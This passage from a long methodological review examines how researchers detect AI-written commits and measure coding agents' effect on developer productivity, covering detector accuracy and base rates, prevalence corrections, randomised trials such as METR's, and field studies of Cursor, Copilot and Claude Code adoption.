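| Google Jules | 0.921 | 0.835 |

The high figures for the last three agents rest on few commits, only 75 for Devin. For Claude Code, TF-IDF performed close to chance, which suggests that the model had learned the vocabulary of particular agents rather than a general AI style. The threshold failed even worse than the ranking. XGBoost detected 0.5% of Claude Code's commits at the threshold chosen for the agents in its training data.

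AgenTag reports an AUC of 0.84 for detecting when an AI pull request came from none of the four agents it can identify. The test did not include human pull requests, so the figure does not measure how well AgenTag distinguishes AI-written code from human-written code.

Horikawa and colleagues could not label Codex commits, so any without a recognised mark are in their human-labelled group. The detectors may therefore have learned to classify the style of Codex, one of the most widely used agents, as human.

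A detector's accuracy also changes over time. An XGBoost model trained only on commits from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The drop coincided with a change in how Copilot's work reached the main branch. In February 2026, 26.3% of its commit messages had an "Initial plan" line. By April only 8.8% did, though the share later recovered. Someone using this model to track Copilot's activity could have mistaken these changes in accuracy for a real fall and recovery.

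More recent training data improved detection of Claude Code but not of Copilot. On commits from August 2026, TF-IDF's AUC for Claude Code was 0.631 after training on June 2025 alone and 0.801 after training on every month up to July 2026. But retraining requires newly labelled examples, and the labels come from agents' signatures, so researchers would have no simple way to update a detector for an agent that stopped signing its work.

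### What a flagged commit means

The precision of a detector depends on how common AI work is. The base-rate formula is

precision = recall × AI share ÷ (recall × AI share + false-positive rate × (1 − AI share))

where the false-positive rate is the share of human commits that the detector wrongly flags. For the best detector in the full test, TF-IDF on messages and code, the recall of 0.497 and the precision of 0.332 imply a false-positive rate of about 6.3%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 commits.

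| AI share | AI commits flagged | Human commits flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 621 | 7% |
| 5.9% | 293 | 590 | 33% |
| 30% | 1,491 | 439 | 77% |
| 60% | 2,982 | 251 | 92% |

The same detector would be useless as evidence in a project with little AI work and fairly reliable in one where agents write most of the code. This assumes its recall and false-positive rate are the same in both projects, but the results for new agents make that doubtful.

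A detector's precision can rise just because the agent it looks for becomes more common, as happened in real data for Claude Code. As Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%, the precision of the XGBoost model trained in June 2025 rose from 0.028 to 0.320. The model itself had not improved, and it never caught more than 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any later month.

Base rates also explain most of the apparent conflict between AgenTag's F1 of 0.89 and Horikawa and colleagues' much lower precision. If AgenTag caught 89% of AI pull requests and wrongly flagged 11% of human ones, its F1 would be 0.89 on balanced data, but its precision would be only 34% when 5.9% of pull requests were AI-written.

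A maintainer could still use such scores to decide what to review first. If reviewers checked the 1% of commits that XGBoost scored highest, 32% of those commits would be AI-labelled, more than five times the rate among all commits. But they would find only about 5% of all AI-labelled commits this way, and a high score would not justify accusing a contributor of breaking a disclosure rule.

### Human-labelled commits are getting longer

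All these error rates treat human-labelled commits as human, and those commits have changed. Horikawa and colleagues report these medians for the three periods:

| Period | Words in message | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI assistants | 7 | 16 |
| Before coding agents | 8 | 16 |
| With coding agents | 9 | 21 |

The commits labelled as human have become more like agent commits. A detector trained to separate the two reached an AUC of 0.841 when the commits labelled as human were written before coding agents, and 0.792 when they came from the same period as the agents.

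Changing habits could explain this. Messages grew longer and more of them began with a standard prefix such as "fix:" between the first two periods, before any of the agents in the study had opened a pull request. Projects may have adopted stricter conventions or begun to squash more commits, and developers who read agents' messages every day may have started to write like them.

The other explanation is undeclared AI work. The median number of changed lines supports it, because it stayed at 16 when assistants arrived and rose to 21 only in the period with agents. Robbes and colleagues saw a larger increase in new projects, where people might have been creating many new files. That is less likely to explain the increase here, because all the repositories existed before April 2020 and the same ones supply the data for each period.

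Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the timing how much each contributes. AI may have contributed even to the early growth in messages, since chatbots could already write commit messages in 2023. Horikawa and colleagues plan to inspect high-scoring human-labelled commits by hand, but the AgenTag audit shows that this approach is limited, because a reader can rarely prove AI use without a declaration to confirm.

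The detectors' true accuracy depends on which explanation is right. Out of 10,000 commits, TF-IDF flags 590 that are labelled human, and the study counts all of them as false alarms. If 5% of the human-labelled commits were actually AI-written and the detector caught half of those, about 235 of the 590 flags would be correct. Its precision would then be 60%, not the measured 33%.

### Estimating the AI share from a detector

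A detector that is too unreliable to label single commits might still help to estimate how much AI work a project contains. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and their standard solution is the Rogan–Gladen correction. It starts from the fact that flagged commits are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

flagged share = recall × AI share + false-positive rate × (1 − AI share)

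Solving for the AI share gives

AI share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector with a recall of 0.497 and a false-positive rate of 0.063 flags 19.3% of a project's commits. The estimated AI share is (0.193 − 0.063) ÷ (0.497 − 0.063), or 30%, and calculating it doesn't require knowing which of the flagged commits are AI work.

The correction works only if both error rates apply to the project. Researchers measured recall on declared commits with the signature removed, but undeclared work may look different because it may come from other agents or from developers who rewrite the messages. If 30% of the commits are AI work but the detector catches only a quarter of them, it will flag 11.9% of all commits, and the correction will give an AI share of 13%. If it catches only 5% of them, the estimate will fall slightly below zero.

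Like Elkan and Noto's method, this one has the weakness of assuming that declared AI work is typical of all AI work. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge that detecting masked commits is not the same as detecting undeclared use, and they recommend recording authorship when a commit is made. Studies that use a classifier to relate AI use to programmers' output depend on a similar assumption.

Errors in the false-positive rate matter most where AI work is rare. If a project has no AI work, but its developers write long messages and the detector flags 8% of their commits instead of 6.3%, the project will appear to have an AI share of 4%.

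Undeclared AI work in the human-labelled test commits causes a less obvious error. Suppose 10% of those commits are AI work and the detector flags them as often as it flags declared AI work. The true AI share of the test set is then 15.3%, but the correction gives 5.9%, the declared share. The flags on undeclared AI work were counted as false positives, so the correction subtracts them.

Researchers could measure a detector's false-positive rate on commits from before AI assistants, which contain no hidden AI work. But people wrote shorter commit messages then, so the rate would probably be too low for human commits today, and the corrected estimate would count some of them as AI-written. Calculating the AI share with rates from both old and recent commits would at least show how much the estimate depends on that choice.

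### Can frontier models do better?

General-purpose AI models have become very good at recognising AI-written prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 36,427 documents, including essays, peer reviews, news and fiction. The models were given a document and a simple prompt, with no examples or web access. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts.

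At that rate, and with an AI share of 5.9%, precision would be 99.8%, so the base-rate problem almost disappears. The false-positive rate may be higher on new material. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that a commercial detector had classed as human, although some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written. Even at 0.5%, precision would be 92%.

Long pull request descriptions are the part of the record most like these documents, so frontier models may already be able to identify the AI-written ones reliably. The code could still have a different author than the description.

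The documents in the study averaged 751 words, about ten times the length of a typical Claude Code commit message. Desai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that AI text is harder to detect in short passages, and they found a similar pattern when models had to name a human author. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

Mixed authorship also reduced accuracy. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the text, the leading models identified the AI prose in 77% to 81% of cases. Some of these texts had received only light edits, as many commit messages probably do.

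Imitation can also make AI writing harder to detect. Epoch AI, a research group, asked three AI models to write in the style of particular authors. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that commercial detectors were nearly flawless on ordinary AI text but missed up to one in five of the imitations. A coding agent that follows a project's house style could be hard to detect for the same reason.

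Horikawa and colleagues tested whether a frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, could identify AI-labelled commits from their masked messages and code changes. Half of the 4,000 commits in the test were AI-labelled. The model's AUC was 0.797 without examples and 0.802 with 16. XGBoost scored 0.783 on the same commits, and a CodeBERT classifier trained on 100,000 commits scored 0.846. If AI commits made up 5.9% of the total, GPT-6 Sol's precision would be about 15%.

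The model's success with prose therefore did not carry over to commits, at least as measured by the labels. Part of the gap could come from the labels, because a model that correctly recognised undeclared AI work would be marked wrong. The prose study also used a newer version, GPT-6.1 Sol, and results vary greatly between models. GPT-6 Luna scored only 0.664 on the same commits.

There is less evidence on code without accompanying text. Desai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Barkhordar and Thapa, which found that language models can use surface features of style to judge where code came from but fail once researchers control for those features.

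## Randomised trials of developer productivity

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which developers may use AI, or on which tasks, before the work begins, and then compare the results. They don't have to infer from finished code whether AI wrote it, as a detector does, so a missing trailer or a squashed commit can't put work in the wrong group. Random assignment also makes skilled developers and hard tasks about equally common in both groups.

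Researchers randomise only who is allowed to use AI. People in the control group may use it anyway, and people in the AI group may ignore it. Both behaviours pull the measured effect towards zero. The outcome can also be unclear if nobody knows how long a task took or whose work a pull request contains.

### Company trials of Copilot

The largest trials predate coding agents. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three trials from 2022 and 2023, when GitHub Copilot only completed code as people typed. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave randomly chosen developers access before the rest. Using Copilot raised the number of pull requests a developer completed per week by an estimated 26%. Even with 4,867 developers, the standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly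 lie between 6% and 46%.

Many developers given access to Copilot didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the treatment group signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails, sent more than five months into the trial, raised the share to 42.5%. If Copilot made its users 26% more productive, the treatment and control groups would have differed by only about 2% at the initial take-up and 11% after the reminders. Cui and colleagues correct for this by estimating the effect on developers who adopted Copilot because they had access. They count people as adopters from their first use, even if they soon stopped, so the estimate may understate the gain from regular use.

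Microsoft ended its trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group had heard of AI coding tools and were asking for access. By January 2024, 64.0% of the former control group had adopted Copilot, compared with 75.6% of the treatment group. ChatGPT was released midway through the trial, and the usage data covered only Copilot, so they would not show whether developers in either group used ChatGPT.

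These trials would be harder to repeat with today's agents, because some agents submit pull requests from their own accounts. With a completion tool, all pull requests came from developers' accounts, so it was clear whose to count.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly assigned each task, rather than each developer, to allow or forbid the use of AI.

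The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. On 136 tasks they could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110, they could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete, but they could use search engines that use AI in the background.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw difference in average times was 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder by the developers' advance estimates, and the 19% adjusts for that. The result applies to early 2025 tools used by developers who knew their projects very well, so it is not a guide to what current agents can do.

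Becker and colleagues used screen recordings to check whether developers had followed the rules. Developers used AI in 3 of 54 recordings of no-AI tasks, at least once apparently by accident. In 16.4% of the 44 recordings from the AI group, they never prompted a model, which the rules allowed. If these rates held for all 246 tasks, random assignment raised AI use by about 78 percentage points, and the slowdown on the tasks where assignment determined whether developers used AI was about 24%. Imperfect compliance probably made the slowdown look smaller than it was. The recordings could not show AI use on another device.

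The recordings also provided a check on the developers' own time reports. On the recorded tasks, the slowdown was 24% by reported time and 25% by recording length.

Fixing the tasks in advance mattered because AI can increase the amount of code without increasing the amount of work done. Developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour they had expected the task to take without it. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), but a trial that counted lines might have reported a gain where this one found a loss. Becker and colleagues also object to counting pull requests, since developers may split the same work into more of them. Cui and colleagues reply in effect that a company's conventions keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. Studies in the wider literature are also hard to compare because they use different measures. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers,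 Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study uses five.

The developers badly misjudged how AI affected their speed, which is what respondents judge in surveys on AI and productivity. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers were fairly good, however, at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times.

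### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) but called them an unreliable signal of AI's current effect.

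| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. Six of the original 16 developers did not return, so the first two rows don't show the same people going from slower to faster. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller and younger, and Becker and colleagues had thought AI might help more on such projects. The new developers' estimated gain was still smaller than the returning developers', but the intervals overlap too much to draw a conclusion.

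METR's main concern is the developers and tasks missing from the data. According to METR (2026), more developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

If developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, a randomised trial can understate how much time AI saves them. Suppose a group of developers has 100 tasks that would each take equally long without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on 80 of them and by 60% on the other 20, for an average of 16%. If the developers withhold 15 of those 20 from the trial, the average saving on the remaining 85 tasks is about 8%. Random assignment still gives an unbiased estimate for the tasks they submit, but that estimate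 is about half the average saving across all 100.

METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tested the assumption on the second trial's data. AI reduced the time taken by 6% across all tasks, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. Developers' expectations therefore seem to have some predictive value, but TFD deliberately chose a cut-off that made the gap large and did not report confidence intervals.

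TFD also estimated that the speedup might be 20% if half of all tasks and developers were missing and had gains near the top of the observed range. TFD offers this figure as an illustration, not a best guess. Half is probably too high, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld *some* tasks. But the missing tasks may have had far larger gains than any in the data. For example, cutting a task from 20 hours to two would save 90% of the time.

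Lower pay probably made the problem worse. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so it made up for less of the time developers expected to lose by working without AI. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that pay contributed. Since the tools and the pay changed together, the two trials can't show how much each mattered.

Unfinished tasks may also have hidden some of the speedup. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they could not use AI, and one completed none of the no-AI tasks. If developers gave up on the tasks that were taking longest, the recorded no-AI times are too short.

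Another possible bias would instead raise the measured speedup. In a reply quoted by Willison (2025), Nate Rush, who worked on both trials, noted that developers with a lot of AI experience might become worse at programming without it. The measured speedup would then grow even if the tools had not improved. That larger number is the right one for an employer deciding whether to take AI away, but it overstates how much more developers produce than they did before AI.

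### Recording time when agents work in parallel

Developers in the second trial also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. Suppose a task would take a developer 50 minutes alone and takes 60 minutes with an agent. If the developer spends 15 of those 60 minutes writing instructions and checking the result, and the other 45 on different work, the task takes 20% longer by the clock but 70% less of the developer's time.

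METR (2026) counted time differently in a separate analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which a person typed a message, but only once if several sessions were active. This gives a person's total working time with the agent without splitting it between tasks. A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI.

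The estimated time without AI was about 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent. The person with the highest ratio averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR suggests that a trial in which developers complete one task at a time may therefore understate what agents can do.

METR treats the ratios as a soft upper limit on productivity gains, not as estimates of them. In the 34 cases METR used to check the language model, its time estimates were usually longer than people's. Transcripts also leave out work done without AI. A person who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive over the day. Some of the tasks were also ones people would not have bothered to do without AI.

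### Alternatives to METR's design

One of METR's proposals is to give everyone the same task, so that developers have nothing to withhold. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe in a web browser. They compared an agent that edited the students' code with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. They chose the limited chatbot partly because people in no-AI groups so often use AI anyway. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but understood their own code less well. The study therefore measures the agent's advantage over a limited chatbot, which could be smaller or larger than its advantage over working without AI.

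A trial that measures only completion time would miss a loss of understanding. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports such a loss in a trial with 52 developers, except when they used AI for explanations instead of delegating the work.

Fixed tasks also make a trial less realistic. Becker and colleagues point out that an earlier trial, which found a 56% speedup, asked developers to write a basic web server, a task that probably appears many times in AI training data. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that assigned tasks don't show whether developers get more done in their actual work.

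Shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay would let developers keep working on their real tasks. Someone who would refuse to give up AI on half their work for several months might agree to do so for a week. But developers could still postpone the tasks best suited to AI until the week was over, and a short trial can't show whether AI-written code takes longer to maintain.

Researchers can collect observational data without asking anyone to give up AI, but the labelling problem can return. It does in METR's own example, an estimate that Claude Code writes about 4% of GitHub commits. Transcripts avoid this problem because they record what the agent did, but they lack a control group. METR also proposes questionnaires, and METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, because asking about speed can mislead when AI changes which tasks people take on. Better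 wording doesn't solve the problem of developers misjudging the effect of AI, which they did by 39 percentage points in the first trial.

METR's remaining option for a trial is to randomise developers, so that each uses AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks. But people who depend on AI would be even less willing to join, and the results would be less precise because developers differ so much in their output. The wide margin of error in the Copilot trials shows how serious this imprecision can be.

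A trial can avoid asking people to give up AI by recruiting people who do not yet use it. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes such a trial with social scientists, who write code to analyse data. In March 2026, Anthropic randomly gave 400 researchers who had not adopted coding agents free access to Claude Code for two months. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

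The control group used AI too. Among researchers with free access, 42% used it for data analysis and 34% for data cleaning, compared with 35% and 25% of the controls. These gaps probably understate how much the groups differed, because a researcher with Claude Code and one with a chatbot would both answer yes when asked whether they used AI. If gaps of seven to nine points explained the whole 14% increase in new projects, using AI would have to more than double the number of projects a researcher starts. The result applies only to people who had not yet adopted agents by March 2026. By October, regular use among the quantitative social scientists in Anthropic's surveys had risen from 20% to 40%, so a repeat of the trial would have fewer people to recruit, and they might be less typical of the profession.

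## Field studies of productivity and company figures for AI-written code

Few developers will now agree to work without AI, so many researchers study projects where nobody assigned the tools. These field studies can follow thousands of developers on their own work for months or years. But the researchers usually have to infer from traces who adopted an AI tool and when. If they date adoption too late, they count AI-assisted work in the "before" period, and if they miss an adopter altogether, they can end up putting that adopter in the comparison group.

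### Dating adoption by a configuration file

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured how open-source projects changed after adopting Cursor. Developers can give Cursor standing instructions in a ".cursorrules" file or a ".cursor" folder, and the researchers used the first commit that touched either one as the adoption date. They found such files in 3,306 repositories and kept the 806 that had at least ten stars. Most of these had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

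The researchers matched the adopters with 1,380 projects that had no Cursor files, used the same main programming language and had been similarly active over the previous six months. They then used a statistical model to predict how each adopter would have developed without Cursor, and compared the predictions with what happened up to August 2025.

| Outcome | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
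| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Warnings from automated code checks | +30.3% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |

The gain in speed was large but brief. Commits were 55.4% above the predicted level in the first month and 14.5% above it in the second, with no significant gain after that. Lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month and then also declined.

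The rise in warnings and complexity lasted. The paper's discussion puts the rise in complexity at 25%, but its regression result corresponds to 41.6%. Warnings and complexity are both totals for the whole codebase, so they tend to grow when a project gains code. In a second model that held the size of the codebase constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by 9%.

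He and colleagues suggest two reasons why the speed gain faded. More complex code may have slowed later work, but they estimate that complexity would have to triple to cancel the gain, far more than it rose. They therefore think many developers also lost interest in Cursor. Developers who stop using the tool usually leave its configuration file in the project, so the averages still include them.

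As a check, they looked only at months in which someone had edited the Cursor files, and they still found a gain in speed. This supports their explanation less than it seems to, because every such edit is itself a commit, so the check left out all the months in which a project was idle.

### When the comparison projects also use AI

A project without a Cursor file may still contain AI-written code, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Its developers could have used Cursor without committing the file, accepted Copilot's completions or copied code from ChatGPT. The researchers describe their estimate as the effect of adopting Cursor compared with ordinary practice, not with working without AI.

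If AI use had risen half as much in the comparison projects as among the adopters, the true effect on lines added would be about 57% by the diluted-control formula, not the measured 28.6%. The measured effects on warnings and complexity would also be too small. But dilution is a poor explanation for the fading speed gain, because the comparison projects would have had to catch up with the adopters within about two months of each adoption date, and those dates were spread over more than a year.

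He and colleagues tested for contamination by splitting the adopters. In 382 of the 806 projects, they found files that might indicate another AI tool, usually a settings folder for VS Code, where Copilot runs. Cursor's measured effects were somewhat weaker in these projects than in the rest, as one would expect if some of them had already been using AI. The main findings held in both groups. But this test also relies on files, so it can't detect AI use that leaves none.

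The search for Cursor files may have missed some projects that had adopted Cursor. Khosravani and Mockus found ".cursorrules" in 28,909 projects in their December 2024 archive, almost nine times as many as He and colleagues found through GitHub's search a few months later. Many of the extra projects are probably small or hosted outside GitHub, but some could have been eligible as comparison projects.

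Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, show what can happen when the comparison projects openly use AI. They started with the AIDev dataset, added pull requests up to November 2025, and dated each project's adoption of agents by its first agent pull request. They separated 401 projects with no trace of an AI code editor from 117 that showed traces of one before adopting an agent. They compared each group with projects that had the same history with AI editors.

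Among projects new to AI, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. When the projects being compared already had AI editors, commits rose by 3% and lines added fell by 6%, but neither change was statistically significant. Complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that agents bring lasting speed gains only to projects that have not yet used AI.

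The second result measures what an agent adds to an AI editor, so it isn't evidence that AI as a whole is useless in those projects. If developers on the supposedly AI-free comparison projects for the first group also used AI privately, the 36% would be too low, because the baseline would already include some of AI's effect. The difference between the groups is also uncertain because the second group is small, with a plausible range for the change in commits from about −14% to +23%, and its projects are more popular and more active.

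Agarwal and colleagues argue that their remaining labelling errors mostly make the adoption dates less precise and so pull the effects towards zero. But the study included only adopters with at least ten agent pull requests, which pushes the effects in the opposite direction by excluding projects that tried an agent and then became inactive. The comparison projects faced no such requirement.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using Microsoft's confidential records of Copilot use and public traces of Claude Code and Codex. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier, because current non-adopters might be using AI without leaving a trace.

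They estimate that completion tools raised a developer's commits by 40%, that adding interactive agents brought the gain to 140%, and that adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. These figures average each developer's percentage change, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as one who goes from 20 to 60. Since less active developers gained more, total output probably rose by less than 180%.

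Because the comparison group comes from the year before, anything else that changed on GitHub between the two years, such as habits about how often to commit, counts as an effect of AI. A comparison group from the same year would avoid this problem. Demirer and colleagues found that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends in the 11 weeks before adoption, which makes a large error of this type less likely but doesn't rule it out.

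### Why reviews loosened in both groups

Undeclared AI use in a comparison group can also hide an effect completely. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026), presented at the ESEM conference in October 2026, examines whether developers become complacent once agents join their projects. It compares 11 measures of the work of 669 developers in 103 AIDev repositories before and after agents arrived. The control group was 228 developers from repositories without agent activity.

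Pull request descriptions grew by 76.8%, the only large change that Awan links to agents. Testing improved slightly, and coding effort stayed about the same. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but this happened in the control repositories too. Awan therefore attributes the change in reviews to a trend across software development and finds no evidence that agents made developers less careful.

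The same result could appear if agents did loosen reviews but the control developers were also using them, because the two changes would cancel out. This is a realistic possibility, since many repositories that use Claude Code contain agent commits but no agent pull requests. Human-labelled commits have also grown longer, which suggests some undeclared agent use.

The longer descriptions are evidence against the strongest version of this explanation, that both groups used agents equally and in the same way. Agents write long descriptions, so descriptions should then have grown equally in both groups. The control developers probably used agents less, or used AI to write code and described the changes themselves. But even light AI use among them would make the effect on reviews look smaller than it was.

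Awan's conclusion that the developers themselves wrote more documentation is also doubtful. Unless the study excluded every pull request that agents opened under a developer's account, agents wrote some of the added text.

A third explanation is that reviewers get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent pull requests, and reports that approval rose and scrutiny fell as they gained experience. The agents were also improving during 2025, so the reviewers may have been right to relax. Someone who picked up this habit in one project could also review less strictly in a control repository where nobody used AI.

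Records of AI use in the control repositories would help to separate these explanations. A general trend would be the better explanation if reviews loosened just as much where neither authors nor reviewers used AI, and undeclared AI use would be the better one if reviews loosened mainly where people did use it. The records would have to cover AI review tools, because these could speed up reviews of code written entirely by people.

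Researchers could run an easier test by checking when the change began, since agents can't have caused a change that began before they existed. They could also search the control repositories for agent configuration files and signed commits, and check whether reviews loosened more in the repositories that had them.

### Estimating AI use with a classifier

Some researchers estimate how much AI each developer uses instead of sorting developers into adopters and non-adopters. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions, which are self-contained blocks of code. They applied it to 5 million Python functions that about 160,000 developers in six countries wrote for open-source projects between 2019 and 2024.

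The classifier's training data contained human-written functions, mostly from 2018, and AI versions of the same functions. For each AI version, one language model described the human-written function in English and another wrote new code from the description. The classifier had an AUC of 0.96 on functions held back from training.

Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024. They also compared each American developer's output across quarters, adjusting for changes that affected everyone. Going from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. The gain came entirely from experienced developers, for whom the increase was 6.2%. Early-career developers used AI more but showed no significant benefit.

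The classifier's errors affect the productivity estimate in several ways. According to an earlier version of the study (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), the researchers put each developer's functions in date order and calculated the share flagged as AI, eight functions at a time. They then corrected this share for the classifier's known error rates, using the same formula as the Rogan–Gladen correction.

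The correction gives the right average but leaves a lot of noise in each person's figure. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of AI functions and wrongly flags 10% of human ones, and a developer uses AI for 30% of functions. With only eight functions, the corrected estimate has a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so 10% and 50% would both be ordinary results. Random noise of this type shrinks the estimated effect on output:

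estimated effect = true effect × variance of real AI use ÷ (variance of real AI use + variance of noise)

If a developer's real AI use varies as much as the measurement noise does, the regression finds half the true effect. As this predicts, the estimated effect grew when Daniotti and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over more functions. The published version calls the 3.6% estimate a likely lower bound and gives measurement error as one reason it is smaller than the effects found in trials.

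An error in the classifier's recall would affect the 29% more than the 3.6%. If the classifier caught only 50% of AI functions in real projects instead of 90%, the correction would turn a true AI share of 58% into 29%. Each percentage point of measured AI use would then stand for two points of real use, so its effect on output would seem twice as large as it really is. The 3.6% would stay the same because it is the effect per point, which doubles, multiplied by the number of points, which halves.

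The recall is probably lower in real projects. Daniotti and colleagues report somewhat lower accuracy on code from newer models and from people's actual conversations with AI, and other code detectors have done much worse on unfamiliar software.

The estimate could also be too high. If the classifier tends to flag routine setup code, and developers write a lot of it in quarters when they start projects and commit often, false alarms would make AI appear to raise output. Daniotti and colleagues checked for this by running the analysis on data from before 2022, when almost every flag was a false alarm, and found no significant link between flags and output. This is good evidence about false alarms but not about missed AI code, because there was hardly any AI code in that period.

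AI-written code that the classifier misses could affect the comparison between experienced and early-career developers. If the classifier is less accurate on beginners' code, its errors would hide more of their gain. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) show that regressions which treat a model's output as ordinary data can give biased estimates and invalid confidence intervals, and they propose corrections for both.

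### Problems that correct labels would not solve

Even if researchers knew exactly who had used AI, people who adopt it would still differ from those who don't. Developers often try a new tool when they are busy. If someone who makes five commits in a normal week and 15 in a busy one adopts AI in the busy week, AI will appear to have tripled their output, whether or not it helped.

*Coding Beyond Your Training* (Quispe, 2026) reports that 5,838 developers made 41 more commits a month after adopting Claude Code, compared with developers who had not yet adopted it. Quispe dates adoption from a developer's first commit with Claude as co-author. Every developer was therefore active in the month they adopted, which may explain part of the increase.

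Demirer and colleagues addressed this bias by choosing matches who had opened a pull request on the corresponding day. They also applied their method to two coding tools that don't use AI and found very small effects, which suggests that the matching removes most of the bias.

Matching is harder when adopters are unusual. The model that He and colleagues built to predict which projects would adopt Cursor had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.91, which they present as a strength. But a high AUC means that adopters were easy to tell apart from other projects, so close matches were probably scarce. The AUC was higher still in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, at 0.92 to 0.99.

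Developers also choose which tasks to give to AI. Daniotti and colleagues compared the same person in different quarters, which controls for stable differences in skill between developers but not for differences between their tasks. A developer might spend one quarter building a simple website with AI and the next tracking down a difficult bug without it. The first quarter would have more AI use and more commits, even if AI had saved no time.

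Khosravani and Mockus found that projects tend to adopt agents either at the very beginning or after years of development. Before-and-after studies can include only the second group, because projects that use AI from the start have no "before" period. Demirer and colleagues, for instance, required developers to have been active for at least 11 weeks before adoption. If AI helps most with new projects, such studies will underestimate its benefits.

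A company can avoid part of this problem by following its own staff over time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows the same developers for 28 months at a firm that told them to use AI, from before most of them used it until AI tools wrote most of their code. But once a whole company has adopted AI, it has no developers working without AI to compare them with.

Finally, a commit may not represent the same amount of work before and after adoption. Replit automatically commits the code it generates, so its users can produce commits without deciding to. An agent may also commit after every step, where a person would have committed once a day.

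Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the increase remained at later stages of development. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations of tools.

| Measure | After adoption, as a multiple of the level expected without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
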